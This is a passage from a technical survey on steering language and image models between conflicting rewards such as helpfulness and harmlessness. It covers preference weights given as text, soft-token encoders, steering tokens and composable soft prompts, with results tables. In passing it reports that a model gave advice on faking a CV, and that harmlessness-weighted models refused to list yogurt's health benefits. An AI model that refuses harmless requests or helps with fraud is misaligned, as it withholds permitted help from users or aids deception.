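Suppose the two answers score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7) on helpfulness and harmlessness. With w = (0.7, 0.3), the first wins by 0.65 to 0.56. With w = (0.3, 0.7), the second wins by 0.64 to 0.45. The preferred answer therefore changes with the weights in the prefix, and the model can learn both preferences only by using the digits. If the second answer scored (0.5, 0.2) instead, the first would win at every w, and the model would learn nothing about the weights from this pair.

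Gupta and colleagues tested how two small models from Google's PaLM 2 family traded off helpfulness against harmlessness in dialogue, and quality against factual accuracy in summaries of Reddit posts. At eleven weight settings, the models' outcomes were evenly spaced and dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a text-conditioned model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaging models each trained with online DPO on one reward gave a wider front but a worse trade-off between the extremes. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged 1,000 responses, much as in Wang and colleagues' test, and the new method's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than the baselines'. The lead was smallest over the other text-conditioned model, which suggests that text conditioning did well even without DPO.

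One test prompt was a question about how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the DPO model advised against it and listed the risks. With 0.2, it refused and warned of fines or prison. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave advice on faking a CV at 0.8 and flatly refused at 0.2. Its answers changed more, but neither balanced the two qualities.

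The result depended on the distribution of training weights. In dialogue, when the distribution favoured extreme weights, the model could write helpful answers or harmless ones, but nothing in between. In summarisation, favouring balanced weights made the outcomes cluster around a single point. Gupta and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing a Dirichlet parameter for each task, 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarisation. Training time also mattered in summarisation, where the outcomes were close together after one pass through the data and spread out considerably with further passes.

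### Adversarially chosen training weights

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training, so nobody has to pick it in advance. It starts with a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter αᵢ per reward. Before each update of the language model, the program draws eight sets of weights, generates an answer for each, and estimates gᵢ, the rate at which the average weighted score would rise if αᵢ increased. It then sets

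αᵢ ← αᵢ exp(−η gᵢ),

where the step size η is 0.1 for two rewards. If gᵢ is 0.5, αᵢ shrinks by about 5%. The distribution therefore moves towards weights at which the model scores badly, and the model trains on draws from it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To stop the reward with the larger scale from dominating the choice, the program compares each score with the others in its batch, much like a ranking.

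A model can score low at some weights without needing more training on them. If the possible answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, the best weighted reward is 1 when all the weight is on one objective but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. The adversary would tend to pick balanced weights even if the model already gave the best answer there.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with low-rank adapters and compared hypervolumes averaged over five runs. Bone Soups averages models trained on skewed mixtures of the rewards, and Panacea puts the preference weights into low-rank adapters.

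| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

The lead on summaries is well within the variation between runs. It is much larger on the two dialogue tasks, where MAESTRO's fronts also matched or exceeded those of models trained separately for each setting. Fixed distributions did no better, and sometimes worse. The one favouring balanced weights was the best of three on harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst on humour and helpfulness, so the best choice again depended on the rewards.

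The wording around the numbers also had an effect. Without the descriptions of each quality, the model covered less of the range near the extremes, especially when trading humour against helpfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that some repetition of the digits helped. It is harder to tell whether percentages work better than decimals, because the studies that use them also differ in models, data and training.

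Naming a reward in words can help a model respond to one it wasn't trained on, while a soft token tied to no word would give it no comparable clue. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the text of the prompt, asking for humour and helpfulness. The model still traced most of a Pareto front. In this test and its reverse, the trained models covered a range four to five times as wide as an untrained model did with the same prompts. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one quality was new in each test.

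### Why the results disagree

In Wang and colleagues' tests, text conditioning produced only a narrow range of outcomes, especially in small models. Later work by Gupta and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues doesn't overturn the ranking from those tests, because neither group tested attention conditioning. But it does show that text can produce a wide range of outcomes, so the narrow range Wang and colleagues found still needs an explanation.

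The starting model is one likely reason. The PaLM 2 models had already learned to follow instructions, so they may have needed less training than Wang and colleagues' T5 summarisers to connect a word like "harmless" with a change in behaviour. Model size alone is a weaker explanation, since Gupta and colleagues also got a good front from the smaller of their two models.

Training makes a large difference even when the starting model is the same. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Multi-Objective Online DPO on Llama 2 7B, tried several learning rates and sampling distributions, and found that its outcomes stayed close together after four passes through the data. They attribute this to the starting model, because w rarely changes which answer scores higher if the model's answers don't already differ on both rewards. Yet MAESTRO, which also writes the weights as text, produced a wide front from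 the same base model. One difference is that DPO uses only which of two answers has the higher weighted reward, while PPO also uses the size of the rewards. The original Multi-Objective Online DPO experiments also updated all the parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters.

Some pairs of rewards conflict too little for changing their weights to make much difference. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way, where 50% would be chance. The models agreed 26% of the time for harmlessness and helpfulness, a strong conflict, but 44% for summary quality and faithfulness. When they used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's results collapsed to a single point, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly. Wang and colleagues tested only summarisation, where conflicts may be weaker, but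 this can't fully explain their result because attention conditioning gave a wide front on the same rewards.

The results are also harder to compare because the groups used different measures. Lee and colleagues mainly report hypervolumes, which can be high even when a model isn't very steerable, while the other two groups judged range mainly from plotted fronts. Reward models can also reward changes that users wouldn't want. On one dialogue dataset, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different harmlessness model penalised them.

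Gupta and colleagues suggest soft tokens and better sampling of the weights for future work. With a soft token computed from w, the model wouldn't have to learn what the digits mean, which might shorten training or make its output change more smoothly with w. But a soft token wouldn't create a conflict between rewards that mostly agree, or make a pair of answers informative when one of them wins at every w.

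## Soft tokens computed from the preference weights

A soft token has the same width, d, as the embeddings of ordinary tokens, so a program can place it in front of the prompt and run the model as usual. To condition on the preference weights w, a small network called the encoder turns w into k such vectors. The model then receives the sequence

p₁(w), …, pₖ(w), e(x₁), …, e(xₙ),

where p₁(w) to pₖ(w) are the soft tokens and e(xᵢ) is the embedding of the prompt's i-th token. With k = 20, a prompt of 200 tokens becomes a sequence of 220 vectors. Every layer computes keys and values for the soft tokens just as it does for words.

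The encoder can be trained on sampled weights in the same way as the other mechanisms. After an answer is scored, the gradient passes back through the model to the soft tokens and then to the encoder's parameters. Unlike digits in a prompt, soft tokens can change by any amount when w changes, and the encoder determines how they change.

### Four encoders

The simplest encoder is a lookup table, which stores a separate block of k vectors for each allowed setting:

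P(w) = T[s(w)],

where P(w) is the block of soft tokens, T is the table and s(w) is the row for the setting nearest to w. With two rewards and steps of 0.1, the table has 11 rows. Training can put each row wherever it works best, but practice at 0.3 does nothing for the row at 0.4, and a weight of 0.35 has to be rounded. The table also grows quickly, from 66 rows with three rewards to 1,001 with five. If training drew one setting at a time for 30,000 steps, each of those 1,001 rows would get only about 30 updates.

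A linear layer replaces the table with a formula:

P(w) = Aw + b,

where A has one column per reward and the program cuts the result into k vectors. Suppose there is one soft token of width two, b is zero, and the columns are (0.4, −0.2) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.8) for harmlessness. Then w = (0.7, 0.3) gives (0.10, 0.10). With m = 2 rewards, k = 20 and d = 4,096, the matrix A has 2 × 20 × 4,096 = 163,840 entries and b has 81,920, for a total of 245,760 parameters.

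The weights sum to one, so Aw + b equals w₁(A₁ + b) + w₂(A₂ + b), where A₁ and A₂ are the columns of A. The biases are therefore redundant, and a linear encoder learns one block of soft tokens per reward and averages the blocks using the preference weights. Weights not used in training give tokens on the straight line between the blocks, much as in parameter averaging. The tokens still pass through all of the model's nonlinear layers, so its behaviour doesn't have to follow a straight line, which avoids the straight-line limit on output-layer conditioning.

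A multilayer network lets the tokens themselves follow a curve:

P(w) = B g(Aw + a) + b,

where g is a nonlinear function and a is a second set of biases. The tokens for equal weights can now lie far from the midpoint between the extremes. An unseen w lands on the learned curve between its neighbours, which works well if training covered the range densely. In a gap between training settings, nothing fixes the curve's shape.

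A codebook stores N learned blocks, called codes, and a small network computes how much of each to use:

P(w) = c₁(w)C₁ + … + c_N(w)C_N.

If the coefficients c₁ to c_N are non-negative and sum to one, even a w not seen in training gives a weighted average of codes the model was trained with. A codebook is similar to a multilayer network whose hidden layer holds the coefficients, and differs mainly in restricting them this way.

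| Encoder | Parameters for m = 2, k = 20, d = 4,096 | Weights unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, 11 rows | 901,120 | Rounded to the nearest row |
| Linear layer | 245,760 | On a straight line between the rewards' blocks |
| Multilayer network, 128 hidden units | 10,568,064 | On a learned curve |
| Codebook, 30 codes | 2,457,690 | A new blend of the same codes |

Users may well ask for an extreme setting such as (1, 0), but a continuous sampling distribution almost never draws one exactly. A smooth encoder would treat (1, 0) much like (0.99, 0.01), which may be good enough. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson et al., 2026), a study of image and video generation, didn't rely on this smoothness. It replaced a fixed share of the draws with settings that put all the weight on one reward or, with three or more rewards, split it between two.

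### Comparing encoders in a robot

Hwang and colleagues compared three ways of encoding reward weights for a simulated robot that searches houses for an object. Wang and colleagues cited this work when they proposed soft tokens. At each step, the robot receives a camera image and chooses one of six actions, such as moving ahead or turning. Five rewards cover speed, short routes, exploring the house, inspecting objects and safety. Hwang and colleagues trained the policy with new weights sampled for each episode.

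Their main system encodes w with a codebook. A small network expands w to 30 numbers, which pass through 30 learned codes of 60 numbers each. The result is joined to 1,568 numbers that describe the image and the target object, and the combined vector goes into a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The encoded weights are therefore part of the input vector at every step, whereas a soft token in a language model occupies its own position and has an effect only if later positions attend to it. The closest equivalent in a language model would be to attach the encoded weights to every token's embedding.

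The policy responded to its weights. It scored higher on each of the five rewards when that reward had four times the weight of each of the others than when all five weights were equal. The normalised score for house exploration rose from 0.336 to 0.995, while the score for safety rose only from 0.770 to 0.829.

Hwang and colleagues compared encoders by training a policy with each one for 50 million steps and testing it at eleven weight settings. The second measure in the table is higher when the policy finds the object by a shorter route.

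| Encoder | Success rate | Success weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw weights) | 0.393 ± 0.064 | 0.259 ± 0.020 |
| Lookup table | 0.409 ± 0.007 | 0.284 ± 0.003 |
| Codebook | 0.396 ± 0.027 | 0.298 ± 0.022 |

Hwang and colleagues write that the lookup table beat the codebook on both measures, but in their figures the codebook did better on the second. They preferred the codebook partly because their lookup table takes whole numbers, so (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (8, 2, 2, 2, 2) express the same preferences but give the policy different inputs. The differences in success are small, and neither measure tests steerability. A policy that ignored w would also succeed equally often at every setting, so the lookup table's small spread could be good or bad.

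A continuous encoder also makes it possible to infer preference weights from behaviour. Hwang and colleagues used gradient descent to find the w that made a person's demonstrated actions most probable, leaving the policy unchanged. With soft tokens, a developer could in principle do the same with a sample answer that a user likes. Averaged attention parameters would also allow this, but digits in a prompt wouldn't, because they have no gradient.

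The robot results for this method were modest. From one demonstration, the recovered weights had a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the weights experts chose, where 1 means the same proportions. Guessing equal weights would also score 0.707 against (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a pattern found in half the worked examples that Hwang and colleagues collected from experts. Asking people to compare groups of the robot's routes worked better, reaching 0.935 after 25 comparisons.

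### Training the encoder alone or with the model

The term "soft tokens" refers to two set-ups. A designer can freeze the language model and train only the encoder, or train both together, usually with low-rank adapters in the language model.

With a frozen model, the encoder has to produce input vectors that already cause the wanted behaviour, and there are proven limits on what such inputs can achieve. But one copy of the model can serve many encoders, and removing the soft tokens restores the original model exactly. With joint training, the model can learn what the tokens mean, so the encoder only has to make different settings of w distinguishable, and even a fixed code for each setting might be enough. The choice of encoder probably matters more for a frozen model. A straight line between two useful soft tokens may pass through vectors that the model handles badly, and a frozen model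 can't adapt to them.

Whether the model is trained jointly or frozen also affects how to interpret the results. If w enters a jointly trained model only through soft tokens, any response to w must come through them. But high scores may be mostly due to the adapters, which could improve the answers even if the tokens carried no information. With a frozen model, both the response to w and any gain in quality come from the soft tokens.

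Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, kept the model frozen to measure how much prompting it takes to bring out an ability. Adapters might have added abilities that the model didn't have. In Nordby's conditional soft prompts, each soft token has its own network with 128 hidden units, which turns facts about the task into an embedding. In one task, Pythia models wrote routes through a small grid with obstacles, conditioned on the numbers of wasted and invalid moves. In another, they predicted chess games, conditioned on the players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of strength.

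The networks learned from example sequences, without a reward. A user would ask for an efficient route by setting the number of wasted moves to zero. The conditions are therefore targets rather than preference weights, as in Rewards-in-Context.

On the grid task, the first few soft tokens produced most of the reduction in prediction loss. In the 410-million-parameter model, the loss fell from 3.69 without soft tokens to 1.08 with one, 0.635 with four and 0.544 with 16. It was slightly higher with 64 tokens, at 0.588, perhaps because Nordby had limited computing power and had to stop most runs before they converged. On chess, the loss of the 160-million-parameter model kept falling up to 1,024 tokens, from 2.40 to 0.91. Even then the model often wrote invalid moves, so the tokens had mostly improved surface features such as the format.

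Long prompts also need large encoders in this design. Pythia's smallest model has 70 million parameters and embeddings of width 512. With two conditions, the encoders for 1,024 soft tokens would have about 68 million parameters, nearly as many as the model. A user who always wants the same conditions could compute the tokens once and discard the encoders.

These losses can't show how closely the model follows a change in the conditions, because the soft tokens also convey the task, and knowing the task alone would lower the losses. Nordby notes that a fixed soft prompt plus some ordinary text could often do the same job, but doesn't test which works better.

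An earlier paper, *HyperPrompt* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), used a hypernetwork to generate prompts that condition Google's T5 models on the task at hand. It matched strong baselines with as little as 0.14% extra parameters. The generated vectors go directly into self-attention, so they are closer to a prefix than to soft tokens. The method also conditions on discrete task labels, whereas preference weights can vary continuously.

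### Soft tokens for preference weights in a language model

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, did compute soft tokens from preference weights in a language model. They began with models that rank search results, where they could simply append w to the input. In a language model, they expected raw weights among the token embeddings to disrupt the output. They therefore designed a method called Hyper Prompt Tuning, in which w rescales a learned block of soft tokens:

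P(w) = (U(w)V(w)) ⊙ E.

Here E is the learned block of k vectors, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Small multilayer networks produce U(w), with k rows and r columns, and V(w), with r rows and d columns. The product U(w)V(w) is a mask with one entry for each number in E. A mask entry of 1 leaves the number unchanged, and an entry of 0 sets it to 0. Ren and colleagues used k = 8 and r = 4. With d = 4,096, the networks output 16,416 numbers instead of the 32,768 needed to produce the soft tokens directly.

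They trained the encoder jointly with low-rank adapters in GPT-2 and in the seven-billion-parameter model Alpaca. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For each w drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, they computed one DPO loss per quality and summed the losses, weighted by w. In their online DPO, Gupta and colleagues instead use the weighted reward to pick a single winner from each pair.

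The difference is clearest when the two qualities disagree. Suppose answer A is more helpful and answer B is less harmful. Let z measure how much training has raised A's probability relative to B's, on the logarithmic scale that DPO uses. The weighted loss is

−w₁ log σ(z) − w₂ log σ(−z),

which is smallest when σ(z) = w₁. The best z is therefore about 0.85 at w = (0.7, 0.3), zero at equal weights and −0.85 at w = (0.3, 0.7). Every such pair gives the model a target that moves smoothly with w. In online DPO, the preferred answer stays the same until w crosses a threshold and then flips. If one answer is better on both qualities, however, both methods favour it at every w.

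Ren and colleagues compared their method with eleven separately trained models, one per weight setting, and with averages of two specialist models. They gave these baselines eight soft tokens too, so the extra input positions alone can't explain a difference in results.

| Method | Hypervolume, GPT-2 | Hypervolume, Alpaca | Training time, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per setting | 0.1767 | 0.1687 | 26.2 hours |
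| Averaged specialists | 0.1840 | 0.1427 | 4.8 hours |
| Soft tokens computed from w | 0.1942 | 0.1689 | 2.4 hours |

The training times are in a ratio of roughly 11 to 2 to 1, which matches the number of models each method trains. The time saved therefore comes from sampled-weight training, and another conditioning mechanism could save a similar amount.

The hypervolumes come from the DPO losses on test pairs, where lower is better, and are measured from a reference point of (1.1, 1.1). Before any training, z is zero for every pair, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, on both qualities. The starting model would therefore have a hypervolume of about (1.1 − 0.693)² = 0.166, assuming natural logarithms. On Alpaca, the soft-token model and the separate models are barely above this value and practically tied, which makes the Alpaca result less convincing than the GPT-2 result.

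Ren and colleagues describe their fronts as smooth and comprehensive on both models, which suggests that the tokens did convey w. But the test measures how a model ranks existing answers. A model can make one answer more probable relative to another without writing anything like either, so these results don't show how much a user would notice when w changes.

The comparison also doesn't show whether soft tokens work better than text, attention conditioning or output-layer conditioning, because none of the baselines gives w to a single model in another way. A fairer test of soft tokens would keep the data and adapters the same and replace the soft tokens with a text prefix. Lee and colleagues, for example, add a system message telling the model to prioritize the higher-weighted objective when two conflict. The two methods could also be combined, with soft tokens encoding the weights and a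 system message describing the objectives.

### Soft tokens and modulation in image generation

Golan and colleagues compared soft tokens directly with another mechanism, but in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Its transformer processes the image and the text prompt together. They used two conflicting rewards, one for photorealism and one for looking like a sketch.

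For each prompt and draw of w, the model generates a group of images and the reward models score them. The method standardises each reward within the group, computes a separate loss for each reward, and adds the losses, weighted by w. Training jointly updates low-rank adapters and the parts that process w.

In the soft-token version, the encoder computes

P(w) = E + f(w),

where E is a learned block of tokens and f is a multilayer network. The program places these tokens before the encoded text prompt. At the start of training f(w) is almost zero, so the tokens initially hardly depend on w.

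The main version uses modulation. Every transformer block in Stable Diffusion already rescales and shifts its features using a vector that encodes how far denoising has progressed. Golan and colleagues add a vector computed from w to this one, and add a second vector computed from w to the image features in each block. They also tested a variant with modulation specific to each block, and a hybrid that combined the progress vector with a different form of modulation.

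The shared and block-specific versions produced wide, well-spaced fronts and smooth transitions from photograph to sketch. The soft-token version and the hybrid both gave weaker control and tended to collapse towards the dominant reward. The hybrid's result suggests that the details of the design mattered as well as the choice between tokens and modulation. Golan and colleagues compare the versions with plots and sample images but give no hypervolume for the soft-token version, so it is hard to judge how much worse it was.

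They do give hypervolumes for the main version and its outside baselines, using different scoring models from those used in training.

| Method | Weight settings or prompts tested | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation by w | 5 | 0.870 |
| Prompts rewritten by a language model | 3 | 0.827 |
| One model balancing both rewards, with no control | 1 | 0.683 |
| Separate models with fixed weights | 5 | 0.435 |

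Rewriting the prompt did nearly as well as the trained model without any further training of the image generator, but the only options were photorealistic, sketch-like or an equal blend of the two. The trained model's lead was even smaller on a photo-editing task, where the rewards were for following the instruction and preserving the original image. A version with modulation scored 0.574, while varying the strength of the generator's standard text guidance scored 0.561.

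Golan and colleagues also tried three formulas for including the rewards in the loss, which differed, for instance, in whether they combined the rewards before or after standardising them. All three reached a similar overall front, though some spaced the outcomes less evenly or drifted towards photorealism at intermediate weights. In this experiment, the conditioning mechanism seems to have mattered more than the formula.

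The ranking might not carry over to text. Stable Diffusion learned in its original training to let one vector adjust every block, so modulation by w used a mechanism the model already had. Language models usually lack this mechanism, but they have learned to adjust their output to whatever precedes it in the sequence, which should favour soft tokens. The rewards also differ. Looking like a sketch is a property of the whole image, and the same shift in every block may suit it. Balancing helpfulness against harmlessness depends on what the user asked, so a language model has to combine w with the content of the prompt.

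Training time could also matter. The standard set-up ran for only nine passes through its training cycle. Soft tokens that start out almost independent of w may need longer to become useful, as text conditioning did in Wang and colleagues' tests. The image results do show that joint training doesn't guarantee control, since the model largely settled on one reward even when it was free to adapt to the soft tokens.

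## One learned token per objective, combined at use

An encoder that computes soft tokens from the preference weights w must be trained on many settings of w and retrained whenever a reward is added. A designer can instead learn a separate embedding for each reward and combine the embeddings at use to set the balance. Adding a reward then requires learning only one new embedding. But the model may never have been trained on the combinations that users ask for, so this approach relies on separately learned embeddings working together.

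### Ways to combine the embeddings

Let p₁ be the learned token for helpfulness and p₂ the one for harmlessness. With w = (0.7, 0.3), the possible inputs are as follows.

| Method | What the model receives | Where w enters |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | p₁, p₂ | Nowhere |
| Averaging | 0.7p₁ + 0.3p₂ | The mixture |
| Scaling | 0.7p₁, 0.3p₂ | The length of each vector |
| Composition token | p₁, c, p₂ | Nowhere, unless c depends on w |

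With tokens side by side, the user can only choose which ones to include, in what order and how many times.

Averaging separately trained tokens uses the same formula as a linear encoder. But training an encoder on sampled preference weights adjusts its blocks until their averages work well, while separately trained tokens are never averaged during training.

Scaling a learned token's vector by its preference weight changes the token's influence, but not in proportion to the weight. Most current language models rescale every vector to a standard size before each attention step, so in the first layer 0.7p₁ and 0.3p₁ produce almost the same keys and values. The original length matters in later layers, because each layer adds its output to the vector as it was before rescaling, which changes a short vector proportionally more than a long one. Even a weight of zero doesn't remove the token, since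 an all-zero vector still occupies a position and receives some attention.

A composition token c is an extra learned vector that prompts the model to follow the tokens on both sides of it. A designer could compute c from w, but the experiments below use a fixed c.

### Why averaging embeddings need not average behaviour

Attention gives each position a share in proportion to the exponential of its match score. Suppose a query matches p₁ with a score of 4 and p₂ with a score of 0, and the exponentials for the rest of the sequence add up to 100. Used alone, p₁ would get 35% of the attention and p₂ would get 1%, an average of 18%. But the average of the two embeddings has a score of 2 (ignoring the rescaling) and gets only 7%. Later layers can add further nonlinearity.

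If two embeddings are close, the model's response changes almost linearly between them, so averaging them works reasonably well. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses this argument to explain why models can reason with weighted mixtures of word embeddings, but warns that not all mixtures are equally accessible to the model. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), by contrast, argues that the mixtures stay within the space of inputs the model can handle.

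The argument is weaker for learned tokens, because they can lie far from any word. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) notes that a model is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, not on the space between them. The paper conjectures that this space is "highly jagged and unruly", but does not measure it. When each block has several soft tokens, averaging two blocks position by position can also mix vectors with unrelated functions, because separately trained blocks may use the same position differently.

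Researchers were already mixing learned prompts in 2022, mainly to transfer skills between tasks. *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model* (2022) searches a library for prompts that suit a new task and adds them together, weighting each by how often the search returned it, to avoid depending on one badly fitting prompt. A mixture can achieve this even if changing the weights doesn't move the model smoothly from one behaviour to another.

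### Steering tokens

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained one embedding for each of 15 behaviours and then a composition token to combine them. The behaviours covered the answer's language, length in words, number of sentences and use of capital letters, all of which a program can check.

The first stage turns a written instruction into an embedding by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question such as why penguins can't fly, followed by "Answer in Spanish". An identical copy, the student, receives the question followed by the Spanish token. Training adjusts only that token's embedding e, to reduce

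L = KL(π(y | x, instruction) ‖ π(y | x, e)),

where x is the question and y is an answer that follows the instruction. Both copies divide their logits by 10 before computing probabilities, which makes the student match the teacher's whole distribution and not just its top choice. Each behaviour has 50,000 training questions and ten wordings of its instruction, so that the token doesn't depend on one phrasing.

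In the second stage, Radevski and colleagues froze the behaviour tokens as well as the model and trained only the composition token. The teacher now receives two instructions, and the student receives the two matching tokens with the composition token between them. The loss includes a penalty,

0.5 × (the sum of cos²(c, e) over the behaviour tokens used in this stage),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is zero for vectors at right angles. The penalty discourages c from becoming a copy of any one behaviour.

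This stage used 11 of the behaviours. It left out German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words and answers of three sentences, which had their own tokens but never appeared with the composition token in training. An unseen combination includes at least one of these four. The main test used Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 questions per combination, and an answer was correct only if it showed every requested behaviour.

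| Method | Unseen pairs | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors added to hidden states | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LM-Steer, a learned change to the final hidden state | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Merged low-rank adapters | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens with the composition token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
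| Composition token plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The composition token made a large difference, especially for triples, even though it was trained only on pairs. It also made token order matter less. Swapping the two tokens in a pair changed accuracy by an average of 25 points without the composition token and 5 points with it.

Part of this advantage comes from training the composition token on pairs of behaviours, whereas the merged adapters and the side-by-side tokens were not trained in combination. The unseen combinations were also harder in themselves. German with title case, for example, is awkward because German already capitalises all its nouns. Even with written instructions, which involve no training here, accuracy on pairs fell from 90.7% for seen combinations to 71.8% for unseen ones.

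Radevski and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with model size, but the improvement is uneven. For Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy was 69.1%, 76.9% and 75.2% on unseen pairs, and 60.7%, 59.5% and 68.0% on unseen triples. The advantage of tokens over written instructions also varied between model families. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tokens and written instructions scored about the same on unseen triples, at 39.5% and 40.2%, while using both together reached 52.9%.

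Radevski and colleagues added a fourth token, for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and tested it on the largest Qwen3 model. With four behaviours, the composition token fell behind written instructions, reaching 53.5% accuracy against 64.4%. Using both together reached 67.5%. Accuracy with the tokens alone now varied by 60 points depending on their order.

These experiments test whether several behaviours can appear together, not whether the method can balance them. An answer can be entirely in Spanish and also under 50 words, so those two behaviours don't conflict. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and a user who weights them at 70% and 30% wants a particular compromise. The method has no input for those weights, and its all-or-nothing scoring wouldn't detect a gradual change.

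### Reward-aware tokens in an image generator

*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained tokens for rewards instead of instructions. The image generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Golan and colleagues later used to compare soft tokens with modulation. Among the rewards, GenEval checks whether the image contains the right objects in the right places, PickScore predicts which images people prefer, and the OCR reward measures whether the image shows the requested text correctly.

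Chen and colleagues first trained a low-rank adapter for each reward with reinforcement learning. They then distilled each adapter into a token. The model with the adapter generates an image z, in the compressed form that the generator works on. The program mixes z with random noise ε to give

z_t = (1 − s)z + sε,

where s is the share of noise. The original model, without the adapter, receives this noisy image and the prompt with the new token at the end. It predicts the direction from the image to the noise, ε − z, and training adjusts only the token's embedding to reduce the squared error. The token therefore learns to steer the unchanged model towards images that the adapter would have produced.

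Comparing the gains over the original model shows how much of each adapter's effect its token kept.

| Reward | Original model | With the adapter | With one token | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 32% |
| PickScore | 21.784 | 23.359 | 22.052 | 17% |
| OCR | 0.601 | 0.934 | 0.623 | 7% |

A single token kept only a small part of what the adapter had learned, especially for rendering text. Chen and colleagues still got small gains from adding tokens to a model that had already absorbed all three adapters, such as a rise in GenEval from 0.90 to 0.92 and in OCR from 0.923 to 0.936.

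The user sets the balance by choosing which tokens to append and in what order. With the GenEval token before the PickScore token, the GenEval score was 0.77 and the PickScore was 21.990. In the opposite order they were 0.74 and 22.014, so each score was higher when its token came first. Some combinations failed. For example, the OCR token by itself raised the OCR score from the original model's 0.601 to 0.623, but when it followed the PickScore token, the score was only 0.592.

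Repeating a token to give it more weight had little effect. One copy of the GenEval token gave a score of 0.76, and two, three and ten copies each gave 0.78. For PickScore, every extra copy made the result slightly worse. At best, repetition allows a few discrete trade-offs between two rewards, not a continuous setting of w.

Control was much less stable on another image generator, FLUX.1-dev. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which processes text and image as one sequence, so changing a token disturbs both. If they are right, the same could happen in language models, where the prompt and the answer also form one sequence. But the explanation may be incomplete, because Stable Diffusion 3.5's transformer also processes text and image together, and steering tokens do work in language models. *MapReduce LoRA* also reports experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness with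 Llama 2 7B, but they merge adapters without using the tokens.

### Longer prompts side by side

A single embedding may be too small to hold what an adapter learns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, gave each skill a block of 256 soft tokens. For each skill, they collected correct answers from an expert model trained with reinforcement learning, then trained the soft tokens to make the frozen original model reproduce them. In a mathematics test with a 20-billion-parameter model, two soft tokens recovered 51% of the expert's gain, eight recovered 74%, 32 recovered 90% and 256 recovered 93%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result over several points in training. The single image tokens might also have kept more of what the adapters learned if they had been given a few more vectors, but the two studies differ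 too much to be sure.

Zhang and colleagues then placed four separately trained blocks side by side, for mathematics, code, science and following instructions. In half of the training examples, they had put unrelated text before the block to train it to work whatever came before it. The average score of a four-billion-parameter model over four benchmarks rose from 50.41 with no soft tokens to 67.83 with all four blocks. Using only the matching block on each benchmark gave 65.38, and reversing the order of the four blocks gave 67.72.

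The blocks did affect each other. The science score was 49.24 with the science block alone and 57.77 with all four, mostly because of the mathematics block, but adding the code block lowered the instruction-following score from 66.71 to 64.58. Training with unrelated text in front raised the combined average from 64.50 to 66.60 in an earlier version that used a different optimiser. Zhang and colleagues also tried training each new block with the earlier ones already in place, but this gave a lower final average, 65.17.

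Side-by-side tokens did badly in the steering experiments and well here, probably because the tasks differ. A mathematics question mostly needs the mathematics block, as long as the others don't interfere, while an answer in German title case needs the German and title-case tokens to work at once. Conflicting rewards are harder still, because each token would push the same answer in a different direction. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) also combines independently learned soft tokens without further training, in an algorithmic task and in natural language, but it too concerns skills that add to each other, and it describes itself as an initial proof of concept.

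Zhang and colleagues' method places blocks side by side, so it has no mixing coefficients to tune. They count this as an advantage over merged adapters, but it is a drawback for preference weights, because the user needs a way to trade one objective against another. Their merged adapters allow this. When they raised the coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0, the instruction-following score rose from 62.46 to 69.88 and the code score fell from 63.10 to 56.06.

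Users might state the weights in ordinary words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes learned embeddings that act as new words, which users can place anywhere in a sentence and combine with each other. A user could ask for 70% of one learned word and 30% of another. But the model would have to understand the percentages, and Lee and colleagues found that a model not trained to follow percentages hardly responds to them, even when the objectives are familiar words.

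### Tokens for individual users

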